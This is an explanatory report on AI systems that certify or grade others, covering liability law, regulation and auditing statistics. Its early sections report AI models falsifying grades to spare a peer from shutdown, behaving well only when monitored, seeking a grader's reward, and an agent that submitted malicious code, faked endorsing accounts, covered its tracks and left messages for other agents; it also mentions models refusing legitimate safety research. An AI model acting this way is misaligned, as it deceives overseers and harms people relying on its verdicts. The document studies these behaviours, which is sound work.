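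Gemini 3 Pro invented technical justifications for marking wrong answers correct and noted in its reasoning that this would lift the score above the shutdown threshold. Some models graded accurately when they expected people to monitor them but changed the scores when they didn't. The monitored version of the task also warned that disobedience would lead to retraining or replacement, so the warning may have mattered more than the monitoring. Either way, the grades depended on what the model expected to happen, which is hard to explain as an unintentional bias.

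Claude Haiku 4.5 instead often refused the task openly, called the shutdown unethical and asked for an appeals process. A refusal may annoy a company, but it is much safer for relying parties than a false grade, because they know they have no verdict.

The experiments have several weaknesses. Google DeepMind researchers found that earlier reports of models scheming to save themselves came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of a goal, and that the behavior almost disappeared without such language. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress a goal in this way. But the scenarios did give the model a record of its relationship with the system it was grading, which may itself suggest a story about loyalty. Potter and colleagues say the possible explanations for their results include role-playing, imitation of training data, and an overly broad idea of harm learned in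 safety training.

The replication tested five of the models and found the same direction of effect in most scenarios, but not always the same size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original team also got different results when it repeated its own test of Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, so the 99.7% figure doesn't reliably predict what the model would do today.

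The replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the level of protection didn't differ significantly between the human and the AI system, so loyalty among AI systems is an unlikely explanation. The models seem to grade leniently whenever a low score would harm the one being graded, which would also matter to a company that uses AI to evaluate its staff.

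In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning noted a conflict with the instructions and gave a reason for its decision, so the models don't seem to have simply overlooked their instructions. GPT-4.1-mini classified the reasoning, so the 99% figure depends on another AI's judgment.

Training may change how this behavior appears without reducing it much. At three stages of training, one small model, OLMo-3-7B, had combined misbehavior rates of 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points. Between the first and last stages, the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer that tested only for copied weights would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

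### Changing what a model expects

These experiments put the stakes in a prompt or a file, where a model may recognize them as part of a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied "reward-seeking", which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs, usually during training. They don't count it as reward-seeking when a model earns high rewards out of habit, without any idea of a grader.

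Their method has three steps:

1. They make two copies of a model and train them on invented documents. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task, while the developer's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences.
2. They give both copies the same task, with no reminder of the documents.
3. They compare what the copies do. A habit that ignores the grader would appear equally in both, so a consistent difference shows that beliefs about the grader affect the model's behavior.

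In one task, versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its training had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as training continued.

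These versions had received no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 model the public used. The trend also varied between tasks, and the documents may have made honesty more prominent in general, since both copies of the early version broke fewer promises than before. But the comparison between copies is much better evidence of a motive than anything in *Context Over Content*. It can't show whether the model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or to achieve something else, such as avoiding changes to itself.

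A reward-seeking attester would give the verdict its grader approves. Suppose a developer trains an AI judge to agree with human raters. As long as the raters are right, a judge that looks for the truth and one that predicts the raters' verdicts will get the same score. They differ when a fault is too subtle for the raters to notice, since the reward-seeking judge might recognize the fault and still pass the answer. More tests marked by the same raters wouldn't reveal this.

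Højmark and colleagues studied models that write code and complete tasks, not models that grade others. Their method could be adapted to graders by teaching two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what happens to models that fail, and asking both to grade the same answers. If the copy that believed failing models are shut down passed more unsafe answers, an irrelevant sentence in the prompt couldn't explain the difference.

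### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent invented people to endorse its work during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

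In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly questioned the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The attester here was the maintainer, not Mythos 5, and the fake accounts were supposed to look like independent support. Several accounts controlled by one agent should count as only one opinion, but a maintainer who sees only the accounts can't tell that they share a controller. If the maintainer had approved the code, everyone who installed the package would have relied on an endorsement that the agent had manufactured.

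In the same incident, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. When a company uses several AI checkers, starting them separately may not keep them independent if they can leave messages for each other.

The test conditions made bad behavior more likely. UK AISI had allowed internet access and switched off safeguards, and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to complete within its limits. But some agents took unauthorized actions even when they had correct instructions.

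It is unclear whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This makes it a less convincing excuse that the agent didn't know, though a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what guides it during a long task. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

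An AI attester that gives invalid reasons for its verdicts would be a serious problem even if nobody could establish a motive. A bank or software firm might keep the system's explanation for each approval as a record of why the case passed. If the system can produce a poor justification for an approval it was going to give anyway, that record may reveal little about what determined the verdict.

Anthropic also considered the behavior severe, Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*. Other tests have been more reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They confirmed no sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to help with the research.

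Newer models also behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers examined the July incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because the models were better trained or because they knew they were being tested. Improvement from training should carry over to real work, but an attester that behaves well because it recognizes a test could still shade its verdicts on real cases.

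## Who answers for a wrong attestation?

People harmed when an AI attester passes a dangerous case can't sue the attester, whether it did so because of a blind spot or a motive. The law doesn't treat a program as a person or a company, and a program has no money to pay damages and no license to revoke. Responsibility falls on the operator that uses the system, the maker that sold it, or a human who signed the verdict. If none of them is liable, the relying party bears the loss.

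Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. When Moffatt brought a claim in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. But Moffatt was the airline's own customer. The landlord in the opening example would have a claim that is much harder to win, because he relied on a bank's check of somebody else.

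### Who may sue over a careless statement

If face-matching software performs worse than its vendor promised, the bank can claim under its contract, up to any limit in that contract. The landlord has no contract with the vendor, and none with the bank about the identity check. He would have to show that one of them owed him a duty of care anyway, and courts have long been wary of letting strangers sue over careless statements that only cost them money.

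The classic American case began in 1924, when the accounting firm Touche Niven certified the accounts of a rubber importer without noticing that its managers had falsified them. The auditors supplied 32 copies of the certificate, knowing that the importer would use them to raise money. A company called Ultramares relied on one copy when it lent the importer money, and it lost money when the importer went bankrupt. In 1931 New York's highest court refused to hold the auditors liable to Ultramares for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that auditors would otherwise face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

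Cardozo's court did let Ultramares pursue a fraud claim, on the theory that the auditors had certified the accounts without genuine belief in them. Delve's critics allege that accountants signed ready-made opinions without testing anything. An accountant who did that could face the same kind of claim.

In 1963, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* made it easier under English law to recover losses caused by a careless statement. An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its debts, and the client's bank carelessly gave a favorable reference. The agency relied on it and lost more than £17,000. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that someone who assumes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on it, even without a contract. The agency still lost its case, because the bank had given the reference expressly "without responsibility".

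In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the Lords limited the class again. Caparo had taken over a company and complained that the audited accounts showed a profit when the company had made a loss. Since then, a claimant in a new kind of case has generally had to show that the harm was foreseeable, that the parties had a close enough relationship, and that it would be fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty. Caparo lost because an auditor's report is meant to help shareholders supervise the managers, and Caparo had used it to decide what to buy. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court also tied an auditor's liability to the purpose of the work.

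There are good reasons for these limits. An auditor charges one client one fee and can't know how many other people will read the report. If every reader could sue, audits would become much more expensive, and some firms would stop offering them. A lender can also protect itself, for example by asking for collateral or paying for its own investigation.

### A verdict that strangers rely on

An AI attester can issue far more verdicts than an auditor, at a far lower price. Suppose an identity service charges €1 per check and makes a million checks, 1,000 of which accept an impostor. If five organizations rely on each of those 1,000 verdicts and each loses €2,000, the losses total €10 million, ten times the service's revenue. Cardozo's concern about indeterminate liability seems even stronger here than it was in Ultramares, where the auditor supplied 32 certified copies of a balance sheet.

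But the same example shows that the service could cover the losses by charging €11 instead of €1. An attester with a known error rate can estimate what its mistakes will cost and insure against them, which an auditor in 1924 could hardly do. The main difficulty is that many errors can have the same cause. If a software update makes the system accept one type of forged passport everywhere, the losses arrive together and can't be predicted from last year's error rate. A fixed limit on compensation for each attestation would help, and relying parties would know in advance how much protection they had.

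The landlord would probably lose under *Caparo*, because the bank checked its customer to meet its own legal duties and never offered the result to landlords. A university that receives a Duolingo score has a better argument, because the company sends the score to a known institution that will use it for admissions. Digital wallets are an intermediate case, because an issuer creates a credential so that strangers will rely on it, but may not know who they are or how much money is at stake.

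Much would then depend on the wording of any disclaimer. Ireland's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that a property buyer bears the risk of wrong information unless the seller's side has clearly taken responsibility for its accuracy. English courts have given ordinary consumers more protection. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor valued a modest house for a lender, and the buyer, who had paid for the valuation, relied on it. The House of Lords held the surveyor liable to the buyer despite a disclaimer. If a company uses AI to value homes for lenders, its terms of use may not protect it from buyers' claims.

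Some victims of a wrong attestation never relied on it. The people whose names were on the ABN AMRO accounts had no part in the check, so a test based on reliance doesn't suit them. A better precedent is an English case from 1970, in which a council clerk searched a land register and missed a debt of about £1,828 owed to a government ministry. The buyer of the land received a clean certificate, and the ministry lost its claim on the property. The Court of Appeal held the council liable to the ministry, which had never seen the certificate. But the register existed to protect such claims, whereas a bank could reply that it checks passports to keep criminals out, not to protect the passports' owners.

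Even a claimant who is owed a duty of care has to prove carelessness. A single false acceptance isn't enough, since every attester makes some. The claimant would have to show, for example, that the operator chose a poor system, set the threshold too low or ignored warnings, and most of the evidence is in the operator's own files. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

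People who are hurt may find it easier to bring claims against the maker under a new EU directive on defective products, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses such as the landlord's unpaid rent. It exempts free software that people develop outside any business. If an AI reviewer approves flawed code in a volunteer's package, the company that builds the package into its product is responsible.

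### When a score is already a decision

EU data protection law lets some people seek redress without proving carelessness. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Trust chains make this rule easy to evade. If one company calculates a score and another uses it to refuse a loan, the first can say it made no decision, and the second can say it only followed the score.

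SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made the first of these arguments. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its clients made the actual decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, the difficult question in the case was whether the score itself was a decision. Nobody disputed that software had produced the score, or that refusing credit is a decision.

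The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that it was. In CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the reasoning has three steps:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan.
2. The calculation was automated.
3. It affected OQ significantly, because lenders drew "strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

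The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know how the score was calculated. Information is lost in the same way when a doubtful face match becomes a "verified" badge. The ruling places the duty to explain on the company that has the information.

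Such scoring is now unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where an exception applies, the person scored can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. They can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind the score. The ruling doesn't entitle anyone to a loan, and an explanation may confirm that the score was right.

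A later case clarified what counts as an explanation. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, but it need not hand over the algorithm, as CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* reports. If the agency claims that information is a trade secret, it may still have to show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

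The reasoning could extend to other attesters whose verdicts clients almost always follow, such as a service that rates tenants. It is less likely to apply to a vendor that only runs face matches on a bank's instructions, since the GDPR places most of these duties on the organization that decides why and how to use the data, in this case the bank. And the GDPR protects only people, so a software firm that fails a security audit can't invoke Article 22.

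The ruling also helps people whom an attester wrongly rejects more than people harmed when it accepts an impostor. A victim of identity theft can use the GDPR to have false data corrected, but first has to discover that the fraudulent account exists.

### Banks that rely on another bank's check

Under FATF's rules, which its Caribbean affiliate CFATF reproduces in *Recommendation 17*, countries may let a bank rely on a third party to identify a customer, but "ultimate responsibility" stays with the bank. The bank must immediately obtain the necessary information about the customer and make sure it can get copies of the underlying documents. The rule covers only the checks at the start of the relationship, so the bank still has to monitor the account itself.

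Only some third parties qualify. *Annex 1 Using another bank, financial institution or third party* (2020), supervisory guidance from Better Regulation, describes reliance on other financial firms, and on certain professions, that are themselves supervised for compliance with money laundering rules. Using a software vendor usually counts as outsourcing instead, because the vendor carries out the bank's own procedures on its behalf. Under British rules the bank is liable for failures in both cases, whether another firm or a vendor's software made the check.

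This rule is stricter than *Caparo*, and in one respect better suited to trust chains. Each bank remains fully responsible however many others approved the customer before it, so each has a reason to look at the evidence, and the rule gives it a way to do so. A bank that accepted a signed "identity verified" credential without access to the underlying documents could have trouble meeting the rule's conditions.

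The bank answers mainly to its regulator, though, and not to the people who lose money. In 2021 ABN AMRO agreed to pay €480 million to settle a Dutch criminal investigation into its money-laundering controls, and none of that money compensated fraud victims. The case did not involve deepfakes. The rule doesn't help the landlord either, because he isn't a financial institution and the bank owes him no documents.

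### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, regulates systems before they do harm and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. According to the European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk*, the maker of a high-risk system must put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the law's requirements, before selling it. The organization that uses the system must do so correctly, monitor it, arrange human oversight and in some cases inform the people affected. Under the Act, the people who oversee a system need the competence, training and authority to do so.

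None of these duties applies to high-risk attesters yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a July amendment postponed them. Systems used for purposes such as credit scoring and education now have until December 2, 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2, 2028. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in member states. Developers who follow official standards can presume they comply with the matching requirements, but only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

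The Act covers surprisingly few of the attesters described so far.

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Matching a selfie to a passport for a new bank account | No |
| Scoring a person's credit for a lender or landlord | Yes |
| Grading schoolwork that counts toward a final mark | Yes |
| Confirming a test taker's identity while a human proctor decides who may continue | Usually exempt |
| Preparing a SOC 2 report | Not listed |
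| Approving ordinary code changes | Not listed |
| Grading other AI models | Not listed |

Lawmakers deliberately excluded bank identity checks. The text in Statewatch's *Annex I* leaves out systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, and the European Commission's *Biometrics* gives checks on new traders and bank logins as examples. Lawmakers were mainly worried about cameras that pick people out of a crowd without their involvement. But a face match that wrongly accepts an impostor can seriously harm someone who took no part in the check, so the exclusion seems to leave a gap, which banking rules partly fill.

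The Act's treatment of credit scores is consistent with the SCHUFA ruling. The European Commission's *Essential Services* explains that a score can be high-risk even when the agency that produces it passes it to someone else, including for decisions about housing. The Commission's *Education and vocational training* covers software that proposes grades for a final evaluation, so a system like the one in Massachusetts would count if a European school used it. Language apps for private study don't count if they lead to no credential, but that exception doesn't cover a test like Duolingo's, which does lead to one.

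A company can't avoid the EU AI Act's rules by having an employee confirm each result, because human involvement doesn't change a system's classification, according to the law firm summary Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, doesn't cover a decision that a person really makes. Dividing a system into parts doesn't avoid the AI Act's rules either. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* reports that regulators may assess connected AI systems as a single one, which matters for chains of agents in which each step looks harmless.

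These interpretations come from European Commission guidance, which isn't binding, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). Only the CJEU can interpret the Act with final authority. The Act relies on fines and orders, and gives victims no claim for damages.

### Recent cases and professional rules

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has taken action against companies for overstating the accuracy of their software. It accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its face recognition was free of bias and that a photo or video couldn't fool it. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC said that tests on general text had found 53%, little better than guessing.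 Both companies settled and agreed not to make claims they couldn't support. Neither settlement compensated people whom the software had wrongly judged, such as a student accused of cheating.

Derek Mobley sued Workday in California after more than 100 job rejections. Workday's software helps employers screen applicants, and the company said that employers make the hiring decisions, much as SCHUFA had said of lenders. In 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join an age discrimination claim. These preliminary rulings don't establish that the software discriminated.

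A buyer with a contract can get its money back more simply. In 2025 Deloitte Australia partly refunded the Australian government for a review of a welfare compliance system, after an academic noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. Deloitte, which had used a language model for part of the report, corrected the errors and kept its recommendations.

Professional rules mostly hold the person who signs responsible. In June 2025, the High Court in London ruled on lawyers who had cited nonexistent cases, and warned that lawyers who use AI must check its research against reliable sources. It referred several of them to their regulators, which can end a career. Britain's audit regulator, which published guidance on AI the same month, found that the largest audit firms weren't formally measuring how their automated tools affected audit quality. A partner who signs an audit opinion may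 therefore have little idea whether the software made the audit better or worse.

### The operator or a named human?

The case for holding the operator liable rests mainly on its control over the system and its ability to pay. The operator chose the system, set the threshold and profits from the volume of attestations. It can fix a fault for everyone at once, and it can buy insurance. A clerk can do none of this and couldn't pay €10 million in damages. English law already tends to take this approach. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), the House of Lords held that a director isn't personally liable for a company's careless advice unless he personally took responsibility for it and the claimant reasonably relied on that.

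Supporters of naming a human reply that companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business. A person who may lose a license has a stronger reason to refuse a doubtful approval, and relying parties learn who gave the approval. The list of professions in the British passport rules is based on this reasoning. Naming a person also makes it harder for everyone involved to assume that somebody else was checking.

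The objection is that a named human may be blamed without having control. Suppose a clerk countersigns 2,000 approvals in an eight-hour day, about 14 seconds for each. If one approval in 970 is wrong, as in the earlier example, the clerk will sign about two wrong ones a day. Punishing the clerk wouldn't reduce that number, because the employer set the workload. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

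The question of who answers for an AI system's mistake also arose outside attestation in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver was clearly at fault, but so was the company, which federal investigators criticized for poor oversight of its drivers and inadequate safety procedures.

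Much of the dispute is about which human to hold responsible. A clerk at the end of the process has little power, while the manager who approved the system can change the threshold, hire more reviewers or turn the software off. British banking rules place responsibility on people with that kind of power. Senior managers have written responsibilities, and regulators can penalize them if something goes wrong in their area and they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who took those steps has a defense, and a clerk who must sign whatever the software approves would deserve one too.

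The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code for companies that develop large models, also connects responsibility with power. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) explains that developers must say who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks the most serious risks, and must give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. That would be a sensible test for any named attester. A person who can't see the evidence, delay a release or refuse to sign shouldn't have to answer for the verdict.

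Compensation should still come from the operator. A victim needs someone who can pay, and the threat of losing a license doesn't repay a loss. Making the operator pay also reduces the temptation to hire a person mainly to take the blame. A small company with few assets may be unable to pay, which is a reason to require insurance before it may issue attestations that thousands of strangers will rely on.

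## How can an AI attester be audited and its mistakes withdrawn?

An insurer that covers an AI attester needs to know how often it approves a case it should refuse. The operator can't learn this from complaints, because impostors don't complain about being approved. At ABN AMRO, one man opened dozens of accounts over several months before one odd application exposed him. Rereading approved cases is also inefficient. In the earlier example, 10 of 9,712 approvals were wrong, so an auditor who reread 200 of them at random would have about an 81% chance of seeing no mistakes.

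### How many bad cases an audit needs

A more direct test is to give the attester cases that the auditors already know are bad. Suppose it catches all of them. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of catching n in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditors can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication. It works for more than about 30 cases.

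To show that the miss rate is under 1%, the auditors therefore need about 300 bad cases with no misses. To show that it is under 0.1%, they need about 3,000. If they find one miss in 300, they can show only that the rate is under about 1.6%, and they need about 475 bad cases in total, with no further misses, to show that it is under 1%.

Finding the bad cases takes the most work. If 1% of applications are bad, auditors have to check about 30,000 random ones to find 300, and establish the ground truth for each. Checking only approvals wouldn't reduce the work. If the attester misses 1% of bad applications, about one approval in 10,000 is wrong, and by the same rule auditors would have to check about 30,000 approvals without finding a mistake to show that the share is that low. Planting 300 known fakes among the ordinary applications gives the same statistical confidence with a hundredth of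 the checks.

Much smaller audits are enough when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing whether people at AI companies still understand the research that AI does for them. It calculates that if a quarter of cases fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 1% failed, the chance would be about 16%.

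*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a related result about calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When the number of checks multiplied by the error rate is below about 1, no method can detect miscalibration as large as the error rate itself. If an auditor checks 200 verdicts from a model that errs once in 1,000, that product is only 0.2. Calibration is therefore harder to audit in better models. Error rates are also harder to measure for small groups of people. To measure a separate miss rate for a group that makes up 5% of applicants, auditors would need about 600,000 random checks to find 300 bad cases in that group.

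In practice, people often check far fewer. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a manual check of ten verdicts from each of three AI judges, and acknowledges that ten can reveal only substantial errors. Even ten correct verdicts on random cases would be compatible with an error rate of 26%. The human checker disagreed with one of the judges on three verdicts, which the paper attributes to the human misreading the instructions, so an auditor's mistakes can also make an audit inaccurate.

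### What planted cases leave out

The 3/n limit applies only to bad cases like the ones the auditors planted. A bank can buy 300 fakes from a testing laboratory, but none of them will be made with a technique that criminals invent next month.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. If one program produced all 300 fakes, software that catches the first will probably catch the rest, and the audit has tested little more than one case. Thirty techniques with ten examples each would be better evidence about fakes in general. But ten examples are too few to judge reliably how well the software catches any single technique, so a bank worried about a particular one should test it separately.

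An attester may also recognize a planted case, for example because the applicant has no history or the code comes from an unfamiliar author. If it does, its good results may not carry over to real cases. Building planted cases from real ones makes them harder to recognize. Auditors can also compare the results with how the attester handled bad cases that were discovered another way, such as through a police investigation.

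A planted applicant usually makes only one attempt, whereas a real impostor can come back with another document. Auditors who plant a security weakness in a company's code also have to make sure someone removes it before the code reaches customers.

### Where to spend a limited checking budget

Auditors have four main ways to find mistakes, and these fail in different ways.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
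|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Covers every kind of case, including ones nobody anticipated | Finds very few errors when errors are rare |
| Planted cases | Measures the miss rate with few checks | Covers only known kinds of bad case |
| Risk-based sampling | Finds more errors per check | Overlooks errors in cases that seem safe |
| Later outcomes, such as fraud reports | Reflect real harm | Arrive late and leave out silent failures |

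Vercel relied mainly on later outcomes, counting the code changes that were reverted. Auditors need to check some cases at random to estimate the overall error rate, even though risk-based sampling finds more mistakes.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an expert reviews every verdict whose confidence score falls below a threshold, plus a small random share of the others. If the random share is 5%, each error found there represents about 20 errors among the confident verdicts, so the threshold rises sharply and the expert reviews more. Each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. In the long run, the share of errors that escape review settles near a target the operator chooses. This works even if the confidence scores are poor, although the expert then has more to review.

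How close the share gets to the target depends on the number of errors. The gap is at most

(1/step size + 1/spot-check rate) / number of errors

where the step size controls how fast the threshold moves. If the step size and the spot-check rate are both 0.05, the gap after 4,000 errors is at most one percentage point. After 100 errors it could be 40 points, which is no guarantee worth having. In the two safety tests that Gibbs and colleagues ran, 30% and 21% of the responses were unsafe, far more than the share of impostors at a typical bank.

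For rare errors, Gibbs and colleagues offer a guarantee that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions, which is much easier to meet. A bank whose software errs once in 1,000 decisions would meet a 1% target without reviewing any of them. The method also assumes that the expert is always right.

Other methods could greatly reduce human checking, again mostly where errors are common. *AURA* (2026) chooses which of an AI judge's verdicts people should verify. With people verifying only about 3% of the data, it usually matched or beat alternatives that relied on much more human verification. In one test, the original judge was right only 64% of the time, so there were many mistakes to learn from.

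An operator should judge such a method by how well it works at the share of verdicts the operator can review. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that a common summary score gives results from reviewing 80% of verdicts as much weight as results from reviewing 5%. A bank that can review 5% of verdicts needs to know how many errors that 5% will contain.

One way to audit a panel of AI attesters is to check the cases on which its members disagree. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates when this works, using a mathematical model of nine AI workers that vote yes or no. Each worker normally errs 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases they share misleading evidence and err far more often. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can check about a quarter of all cases.

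| Which cases the verifier checks | Final error if 80% of workers err on shared evidence | Final error if 90% do |
|---|---|---|
| Close votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Random cases | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Cases where a check is expected to help most | 7.93% | 6.73% |

In the right-hand column, misleading evidence often produces a unanimous wrong vote, so nearly a quarter of unanimous verdicts are wrong and the verifier should check unanimous verdicts first. These figures are calculated exactly for an invented panel. To decide which votes to check first on a real panel, the operator must estimate the error rates of close and unanimous votes by sampling both.

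Longer documents need larger audits. Suppose an AI-written security report contains two false claims and an auditor checks 20 claims at random. If the report contains 40 claims, the auditor has about a 24% chance of missing both. If it contains 200, the chance is about 81%. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) recommends that the number of checks grow with the number of claims, or that the operator limit the document's length.

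### Why an update needs a new test

If an AI attester makes no mistakes on 300 planted cases, that result applies only to the version tested. A vendor may retrain the model to recognize a new forgery and accidentally make it worse at recognizing an old one. A change to the threshold, the prompt or the app that takes the photographs can have the same effect.

The signals that guide an audit can also go out of date. According to *Auditing the Judge*, signals from inside a model can help operators choose which answers to review, but only after the operators have tested those signals on the same model, task and procedure. A bank that uses confidence scores to choose which answers to review therefore has to test them again after the model is updated.

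Even if the system isn't updated, the cases it handles change. Wang's formula for how long a calibration test stays valid divides the error the operator can tolerate by the speed at which the system drifts. If a bank can tolerate two percentage points of error and calibration worsens by half a point a month, the result is good for four months. But the bank has to keep measuring calibration to know how fast it is drifting.

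*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models a check that uses few resources but sometimes deteriorates in ways the operator cannot observe directly. In this model, the operator should switch to a sturdier check that uses more resources once deterioration is likely enough. Watching for signs of deterioration helped only when the signs were informative and would have changed the choice of check. The experiments were simulations, so they support retesting in principle but not any particular schedule.

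A bank could rerun its old planted cases within hours of an update, since it already has the answers. It should also add new ones, because the vendor may have tuned the software to pass the old set. The contract has to require the vendor to tell the bank about each update, so that the bank knows when to run these tests.

### DigiNotar and the trouble with revocation

When an audit finds a fault, the operator can no longer vouch for some of the approvals already given. Revocation means withdrawing an attestation and telling those who relied on it, and decades of experience with web certificates show that this can go badly. When a browser connects to a secure site, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority attests that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. The browser is the relying party.

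In June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and from July 10 used its systems to issue false certificates, including one for Google. According to *Black Tulip* (2012), the security company Fox-IT's final report on its investigation, DigiNotar noticed the false certificates on July 19, after restoring an automated test that had stopped working. The test compared the certificates issued with the company's own records. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could find and believed by the end of July that it had contained the problem.

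It had missed the Google certificate. On August 28 a Gmail user reported a browser warning on a support forum, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 50 days after the intruder had created it. By then an attacker had used it to impersonate Google to users at roughly 300,000 internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran, and had probably intercepted some of their traffic.

DigiNotar could not revoke certificates it did not know about. The Google certificate's serial number was missing from its records, according to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011). Browsers could check a certificate's status with DigiNotar's status service, but the service returned "good" for any serial number it had no record of. On September 1, DigiNotar changed the service to treat every unknown certificate as revoked. A list published days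 later still gave 198 false certificates an "unknown" revocation status, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group.

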